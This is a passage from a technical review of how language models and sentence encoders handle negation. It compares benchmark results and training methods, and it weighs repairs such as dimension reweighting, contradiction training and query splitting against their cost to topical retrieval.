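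Zhou and colleagues had found another obstacle in smaller open models, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". In the middle layers, the models represented the negated phrase as a whole, so that "not gas" raised the scores of "solid" and "liquid". Attention in later layers then raised the score of the word associated with the negated term again, such as "frog" in the amphibian prompt. Switching off that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts from 45–58% to 64–69%. The higher figures are the best results across all the layers tried, so they are somewhat optimistic. The two explanations are compatible, since a correction can be too weak partly because later attention counteracts it.

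Models also seem to represent negation in largely the same way across languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) studied six open models in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A direction extracted from sentences in one language could add or remove negation in the others.

### Training the models to change their answers

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method that demands a larger correction when the model was more confident. It takes the logits for the original question and exaggerates the change that "not" already causes:

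target = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

β is the smallest number, starting from 1, for which some other answer leads the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead its closest rival. For example, with invented logits:

| | Madrid | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10 | 4 |
| Negated question | 8 | 7 |
| Target, with β = 2.4 | 5.2 | 11.2 |

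"Madrid" originally led by 6. Negating the question narrows its lead to 1, while the target puts "Paris" ahead by 6. Training moves the model's answers to negated questions towards such targets and penalises any change in its answers to the original questions.

They trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on one of the factual benchmarks and compared three standard methods. Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one for that kind of question. The last two columns cover the five benchmarks not used in training:

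| Training | Answer changed, training benchmark | Answer changed, other five | Right kind of answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| New method | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Penalising the original answer | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning on alternative answers | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Preferring an alternative to the original | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

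With two of the standard methods, the model learned to avoid the original answer but often gave the wrong kind of answer. Fine-tuning made it rely on a few stock answers. The new method avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

A separate comparison tested the new method against fine-tuning. When the answer to be excluded was the model's top answer, the new method raised the change rate from 34.2% to 40.2%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 18.8%. For other answers, the new method raised it from 53.2% to 67.1%. These rates are too low to average to the 85% and 97% in the table, so the comparison presumably covers different questions or uses a different average.

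All the negation tests in this experiment use the same format, so the model may have learned only to give a different answer whenever a question contains a negation word. A test such as CondaQA would help distinguish this from better understanding, because changing a negation there sometimes changes the answer and sometimes doesn't.

### Whether the questions are fair

It isn't clear how much of the models' repetition of the original answers is a failure, because Yoon and colleagues did not measure how often people would do the same. People seldom ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and someone who heard the question might assume that the "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid". "What is by no means the capital of India?" is even odder, but the instructions for checking the questions explicitly said not to reject one for being unusual. The three human annotators judged whether questions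 were well formed and whether answers had changed. Yoon and colleagues contrast the models with psychological accounts in which people use the original meaning to work out what to exclude. A similar objection applies to the BERT example "A robin is not a tree".

Results from Hasan and colleagues suggest that leading models respond to what a speaker probably means. The researchers negated the same questions in two ways, "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" Their answer key treats the two as equivalent, but the second can also sound like a request for agreement, as in "Isn't it correct that…?"

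| Model | Right with "incorrect" | Right with "not correct" | Answered "yes" with "incorrect" | Answered "yes" with "not correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |

(The figures also include the matching pair "invalid" and "not valid".)

An accuracy of 17.5% on a yes-or-no question is far below chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled "incorrect" well, so the low score probably comes more from a different reading of the question than from an inability to process negation. An English speaker who agreed with the statement could also reasonably answer "yes".

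This doesn't prove that the models in Yoon and colleagues' tests treated "not" as a writer's mistake. That explanation doesn't easily account for why the change rate depended on confidence and on favourite answers, unless the models were more likely to treat "not" as a mistake when the obvious answer was very familiar. But Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5, which is another reason to doubt that the test mainly measures how well models understand "not".

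### Stronger models and reasoning

Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes on a test that defines exactly what "not" means. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated sets of rules whose consequences depend on how the reader interprets negation. Suppose the rules are "The lamp is on if the fan is not on" and "The fan is on if the lamp is not on." There are two consistent possibilities, one with the lamp on and one with the fan on. "The lamp is on" is true if it has to hold in only one possibility, false if it has to hold in both, and undefined under a reading that allows a third value. A fourth reading treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails, but with these rules the search for a proof never ends.

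Bao and colleagues generated 120 larger sets of rules, told each model which reading to use and checked the answers with logic software:

| Model | True in some possibility | True in all | Undefined allowed | Failure to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-coder, 32 billion parameters | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
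| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |

The same Claude model that solved all of these puzzles repeated its answer in 40% of Yoon and colleagues' cases, even though the puzzles are much harder than the question about Spain. The best models can therefore apply negation correctly when the task makes its meaning clear. The three open models are older as well as smaller, so size alone may not explain their low scores. All three also changed their answers on more than half of the problems when the researchers only reordered the rules.

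Reasoning before answering probably contributes to these perfect scores, but it isn't sufficient, since DeepSeek-R1 also reasons and doesn't score perfectly. Yoon and colleagues do not report the reasoning settings of the two closed models they tested. Stronger models were already available when their study appeared, so their results don't show how often the best models of late 2026 repeat an answer.

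The clearest evidence on whether reasoning helps comes from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, which asks each question in five logically related forms and requires all five answers to be right. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4's score rose from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negation but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", because it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time. Its overall score stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model, improved from 60.3% to 85.4% overall. Prompting the smaller model to think step by step with reasoning off added only 1.4 points.

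Some of the nested questions contain three levels of negation. People would probably make mistakes on those too, but the benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

### Instructions and ordinary text

Negative instructions can also lower performance, although negation is often not the main reason. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer in an exact number of words and phrased the requirement in different ways. These are the results for nine models:

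| Instruction | Followed |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8% |

The "avoid" instruction scores only 2.9 points lower than an affirmative instruction that puts the number at the end. Comparing only the first and last rows would make "avoid" appear responsible for a 21-point drop. In a larger comparison, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" scored 50.1% despite having two negative elements, about the same as the plain instruction at 49.5%. Models remain sensitive to wording, and tests that vary only the negation can make this look like a specific weakness with "not".

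Results on moral judgements are similarly ambiguous. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that open models disagreed 80% of the time with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store", and counts this as endorsing the robbery. Commercial models disagreed much less often. When the statement was affirmative, the open models endorsed the action in only 29% of cases, so their answers were inconsistent. But a model could have answered "no" to express disapproval of the robbery, in which case it misunderstood what it was answering rather than endorsed the action.

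Tests on natural text avoid some of these problems. One such test, CondaQA, contains more than 200 different negation cues, according to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*. In Tan and Blanco's tests, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 58.9% of CondaQA's questions correctly, compared with 91.9% for humans. It answered a question correctly for all four versions of a passage only 14.8% of the time. Extra training on negation raised its accuracy by less than a percentage point. These models are far too small to represent the state of the art, so the results show only that the problem remains in small models.

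Models already handle negation well in translation, which is a natural task. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* describes multilingual models as translating negation robustly, even though languages express it in very different ways. But to translate a sentence, a model only has to reproduce the negation in another language, without working out what follows from it.

Scale and better training have largely fixed the most obvious failures, such as giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question and its negation. They have also reduced errors on nested negation, especially when the model reasons before answering. Models are still sensitive to how a negated question is worded and still tend to repeat familiar answers, though it is unclear how often people would do the same.

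### Why a good answer does not make a good embedding

A generative model that answers negated questions correctly can still produce poor embeddings. One reason is that an embedding model must represent a sentence as a single vector before any question about it is known, which also makes implied meaning hard to capture. This helps explain why encoders built on large language models still fail many search and ranking tests.

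The shared negation signal suggests a further reason. Suppose that negating a sentence shifts its vector in the same direction whatever the sentence is about. In this invented example, the first number stands for the subject, the second for the temperature and the third for the presence of a negation:

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with "The soup is not hot" |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is not hot | (1, 0.2, 0.5) | 1 |
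| The soup is not cold | (1, −0.2, 0.5) | 0.94 |
| The soup is hot | (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.90 |
| The soup is cold | (1, −0.2, 0) | 0.83 |

The vectors record both the temperature and the negation, so a later layer could combine the two to produce the answer "cold" when the model is asked about the soup. Cosine similarity can't combine them this way. It puts "not hot" closest to "not cold", because both contain a negation, and furthest from "cold", even though "cold" is closest in meaning. Hénot-Mortier found a similar grouping of negated adjectives in BERT and other early models.

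Yoon and colleagues measured the signal in the vectors a model uses to choose its next word, not in finished sentence embeddings. Further training could change how an encoder uses the signal, but that training has to teach the encoder to place "not hot" near "cold". Being able to answer questions about the soup doesn't guarantee that an encoder will place the two phrases close together.

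## Ways to make embeddings sensitive to negation, and what they cost

The simplest methods leave the encoder unchanged and change how its vectors are compared. More complex ones retrain the encoder or add other models around it. Nearly all make the system worse at something else, often at recognising that two texts share a topic.

### Re-weighting the dimensions

If an encoder's vectors contain negation but give it too little weight, a user can try giving it more. Cao does this with triplets of a text T, a paraphrase P and a negation N. The contribution of dimension k to the gap between the two cosines is

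vₖ = TₖPₖ / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − TₖNₖ / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

These contributions add up to cos(T, P) − cos(T, N), so a dimension with a positive vₖ helps to rank the paraphrase first. Cao averages each dimension's contribution over the training triplets and divides all the averages by the largest. If v̄ₖ is the result, the weight is

wₖ = exp(a · v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a · v̄ⱼ)

The constant a controls how far the weights differ. Cao then multiplies every vector by the weights, number by number, before taking the cosine.

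Suppose that vectors have three numbers, for subject, polarity and wording, and that the only training triplet is T = (6, 2, 3), P = (6, 3, −2) and N = (6, −2, 3). (The vectors are invented.) All three have length 7, so the contributions are 0, 10/49 and −15/49, or 0, 1 and −1.5 after dividing by the largest. With a = 1, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 0.22. The table gives each sentence's cosine with T:

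| Sentence | Vector | a = 0 (unweighted) | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | (6, 3, −2) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Negation | (6, −2, 3) | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Another subject, same polarity | (−2, 6, 3) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The weights rank the paraphrase first, but they also raise the score of a sentence on another topic. At a = 1, that sentence is closer to T than the negation is, which would be a poor result in a search by topic.

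Cao first learned weights from STS pairs and their simple negations. On new triplets of the same kind, the eight universal encoders' average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while their correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 86.6 to 85.7. On SemAntoNeg, which has a harder mixture of negations and antonyms, these weights raised average accuracy by only 2.4 points.

Learning the weights from SemAntoNeg itself worked much better. Training on 200 items raised average accuracy on the rest from 59.2% to 73.7%, and with 1,000 items it reached 75.2%. Three encoders based on large language models gained about 12 points.

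The 15-point gain on negation came from the SemAntoNeg weights, while the one-point loss on similarity came from the STS weights. Cao does not report how the SemAntoNeg weights affect similarity ratings, so the two figures don't measure a trade-off. The training and test items share one sentence pattern and many of the same adjectives, so the gain on other kinds of negation could be much smaller.

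Re-weighting is still worth trying first because it takes little computation. A search engine can apply the weights to vectors it has already stored. Cao suggests keeping the original vectors for tasks that depend on topic. However, one weight per dimension can't represent a rule that combines dimensions, such as one that places "not hot" near "cold".

### Training on contradictions

Training on randomly mismatched sentences does little to make an encoder sensitive to "not". NLI data provide harder mismatches in the form of contradictions. A contradiction normally describes the same scene as its partner, so the encoder must learn to use other differences to separate them. The entailment pairs also help, and Vahtola and colleagues suggest that some of them closely resemble the paraphrases in SemAntoNeg.

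The 15 NLI-trained encoders in their comparison scored between 66.6% and 93.6% on that test. Contradictions in NLI data often contain a negation word, so an encoder might have learned only to separate sentences with "not" from those without it. That shortcut would fail here because it would place "I'm guilty" closer to "I'm innocent" than to the correct match, "I'm not innocent". The best encoders must therefore have learned something about how negation and antonyms combine, at least in this pattern.

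The same training can make an encoder worse at recognizing ordinary paraphrases. The NLI-trained BERT that scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg scored 75.9% on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus. A likely reason is that entailment needs to hold in only one direction. "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers", so training may pull their embeddings together, although the second sentence leaves out what the people are doing. In the news sentences of the Microsoft corpus, a missing detail like this can decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The models that exceed 90% on that corpus were fine-tuned for paraphrase and the NLI-trained BERT was not, so comparing their scores somewhat exaggerates its weakness.

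Contradictions don't always reduce performance on similarity. When Gao and colleagues added them to SimCSE's training, its score on the standard similarity benchmark rose.

### Training on generated negations

NLI contradictions often change more than the polarity. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh built the CANNOT dataset to isolate negation, and describe it in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. Most of its negated pairs are claims from Wikipedia and their refutations. Many refutations also changed other facts, so they kept only pairs with similar wording and length. They added smaller sets, including 2,110 review sentences negated by a rule-based program, and used a language model to paraphrase each original. Including each pair in both orders gave 68,780 pairs, half negated and half equivalent.

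They trained two models on CANNOT and some human-rated translations. NegMPNet is a version of all-mpnet-base-v2, the general-purpose encoder that got about a third of the SemAntoNeg items right. NegBLEURT is a version of BLEURT, a metric that grades generated text against a reference by passing both through BERT.

One test used a benchmark of damaged translations to measure how much each metric's score fell when a translation was negated. This sensitivity rose from 0.14 for the original encoder to 0.65 for NegMPNet. NegBLEURT reached 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20, a standard version of the metric. The encoder's sensitivity to antonyms also rose, from 0.07 to 0.24, but its sensitivity to a replaced name fell from 0.12 to 0.04, so NegMPNet is worse than the original encoder at detecting, for example, a changed drug name.

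The original encoder and NegMPNet learned from plain negations at best. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues used more varied negations in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. For each of 31,000 sentences, GPT-3.5 wrote four negations: one with "not", one with a word such as "no" or "never", one with an affix, and one with an antonym or other negative word. It also wrote two hedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". Training treated the hedged versions as matches for the original sentence and the negations as mismatches.

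The resulting encoder, HedgeMPNet, also started from all-mpnet-base-v2. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the contradiction "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with the paraphrase "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, its similarity to the contradiction was 0.39 and its similarity to the paraphrase was 0.85.

Truong and colleagues compared the three encoders on NevIR, on ExcluIR and on MTEB, a collection of 56 general datasets:

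| Test | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance 25) | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR (chance 50) | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| MTEB classification | 65.1 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| MTEB clustering | 43.7 | 38.5 | 36.9 |
| MTEB retrieval | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| MTEB similarity | 80.3 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| MTEB average | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

HedgeMPNet slightly beat GritLM-7B, the best bi-encoder in the NevIR reproduction, with a small fraction of its parameters. But HedgeMPNet's training also cut its retrieval score by more than seven points. Both groups describe general performance as roughly preserved, but the average stayed about the same only because gains in classification offset losses in search and clustering.

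The changes on individual datasets are larger. Anschütz and colleagues report that NegMPNet's accuracy at labelling Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable rose from 67.1% to 86.1%. Its score for retrieving scientific papers relevant to a claim fell from 65.6 to 30.8, and its score for finding counterarguments fell from 46.5 to 19.5. An encoder that places opposites far apart should do badly at finding counterarguments, but this can't be the whole explanation for the losses, because its score on financial questions also nearly halved.

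Another likely cause is that these training sets contain few wrong matches about other subjects, so training does little to keep the encoder from ignoring the subject. Stance training led to topical collapse in much the same way. Van den Elsen and colleagues saw a related change after training a bi-encoder on NevIR. The model stopped matching exact names and returned documents about other well-known people.

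Several choices limit the damage:

- **Include milder matches.** When Truong and colleagues trained on negations without the hedged sentences, retrieval on a smaller set of benchmarks fell from 48.5 to 30.9. With the hedged sentences included, it fell to 34.6.
- **Use less data.** Negation scores improved with as few as 10,000 triplets, and Truong and colleagues found the best balance at about 150,000 of their 248,000.
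- **Choose when to stop.** Van den Elsen and colleagues saved versions of a cross-encoder during training. The version that did best on NevIR's validation data scored 71.3% on the test and 0.16 on ordinary web search. A version chosen for both scored 71.6% and 0.30.

### Penalising false completions

BERTNOT, which Hosseini and colleagues introduced in 2021, works on blank-filling instead of distances. Its training data include negated sentences with a word that would make them false. For such a word x, an unlikelihood objective has the form

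loss = −log(1 − P(x | negated sentence))

If the model gives "fly" a probability of 0.8 in "Birds cannot ___", the loss is 1.61, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.1. This objective teaches the model which word to avoid without singling out one of the many true endings as correct. A second objective keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original BERT.

According to Cao's review, the method worked with BERT-base but not with BERT-large. Better completions also don't guarantee better distances between sentence vectors.

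Training generative models on negation can also weaken their other abilities. Truong and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to detect whether two sentences had opposite meanings. Its NevIR score rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, but its score on school math problems fell from 75.4% to 67.1%, mostly because of calculation errors. Yoon and colleagues' training method reduced general capabilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

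### Splitting the query

When the negation is in the query, a search system can handle it outside the encoder. A language model splits a query such as "earnings forecasts, but not for 2024" into what the user wants and what they want to avoid. The system then raises the scores of documents close to the first part and lowers the scores of those close to the second.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DEO*, do this by moving the query's vector. If q is the original vector, pᵢ are the vectors of the wanted phrases and nⱼ those of the unwanted ones, they look for a vector e that makes this quantity small:

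L(e) = λₚ · average‖e − pᵢ‖² − λₙ · average‖e − nⱼ‖² + λₒ · ‖e − q‖²

For text they set λₚ and λₙ to 1 and λₒ to 0.2. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

e = q + 5(p̄ − n̄)

where p̄ and n̄ are the averages of the wanted and unwanted vectors. The method therefore adds what the user wants and subtracts what the user doesn't. In practice it takes only 20 steps towards this point, and the limit matters. One of the settings they tested weights the unwanted phrases twice as heavily as the wanted ones. With that setting, L has no minimum, and the vector would keep moving away indefinitely.

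On NegConstraint, which tests queries that exclude something, the method raised the mean average precision of the encoder BGE-large from 0.63 to 0.73. On NevIR it raised the scores of three encoders by only two to three points. NevIR is difficult because of negations inside the documents, which splitting the query does not address.

E-SENS, the method of Kim, Myung and Han that subtracts a multiple β of each document's similarity to the excluded phrase, is closely related. Because

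s(d, q) − β · s(d, q_trap) = d · (q − β · q_trap)

it also amounts to searching with a single altered vector, apart from a rescaling of the scores.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that a single query vector can never handle negation properly. Their example is an image search for a car without a traffic light. An earlier method removes the "traffic light" direction from the query vector, so a traffic light neither raises nor lowers an image's score, and a car at a traffic light scores as well as a car alone. To rank the car alone higher, the query vector needs a negative component in that direction. They show that pulling matching images and captions together provides no training signal for a negative component, because images only show what is present.

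This explains well why training fails, but it doesn't rule out repairing a single vector. E-SENS can subtract more than the vector's whole component along the direction, which makes that component negative.

Their own method adds a separate penalty that grows when the unwanted object seems to be in the image. On test collections where many images contain both the wanted and unwanted objects, mean average precision was 63.2 for ordinary CLIP, 68.8 for a version retrained on negated captions and 82.8 for the new method. Retraining reduced CLIP's score on ordinary retrieval from 65.3 to 54.9, while the new method left it almost unchanged at 65.2.

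Splitting adds a language model call for every query, and a bad split can exclude the wrong thing. When Lee and colleagues used a small open model for the split instead of GPT-4.1-nano, BGE-large's score fell from 0.73 to 0.69. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) compared automatic splits with human ones on 120 image and video queries and found no sign that the automatic splits systematically made retrieval worse, though the sample was too small to show that they were equally good. E-SENS also works less well when the wanted and excluded documents are nearly identical in subject, such as a book and its film adaptation.

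### Adding a second model

A second model that reads both texts, such as a reranker, can catch negations in documents as well as in queries without changing the encoder. But it must have learned the right distinction, since rerankers trained only for relevance did little to correct stance errors. It also can't recover a document that the first search missed.

Sahoo (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, built a biomedical system to find studies that support a claim and studies that contradict it. Filtering the embedding results found more contradictions but lost supporting studies, which is a serious problem when a system needs both. Sahoo switched to keyword search for both, which scored 0.810 for recall of supporting evidence and 0.750 for contradictions. Keyword search doesn't recognise a contradiction either, so the result probably depends on how the system words its searches.

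### How to choose

1. **Name the use.** Decide what the system should do with a text that denies the query. For sorting an archive by topic, the closeness of opposites is useful and there may be nothing to repair.

2. **Build triplets from that use.** Take real texts and have people check a paraphrase and a negation of each. Include affixes and antonyms as well as "not", and some paraphrases that keep most of the original words, so that word overlap doesn't decide the result. Li, Michail and colleagues, in *Sentence Smith*, offer a way to produce controlled edits. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph by rule and generates a new sentence from it. With 100 triplets and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, and with 400 it is about four.

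3. **Test several encoders before repairing one.** Encoders of similar size differ so much on negation that switching may help more than any repair.

4. **Match the repair to the failure.** If the encoder ranks the triplets correctly when word overlap is equal but fails otherwise, try re-weighting. If it stays near chance, its vectors may lack the information, and it needs further training or a second model. For exclusions in queries, try splitting. For negations inside long documents, use a second model.

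5. **Retest on negation and on topic.** Keep some triplets out of the repair, preferably with kinds of negation that it did not use. Then run the system's ordinary searches again and compare the results with those from before the repair. Decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and check each task separately, because an average can hide a large loss in the one that matters.
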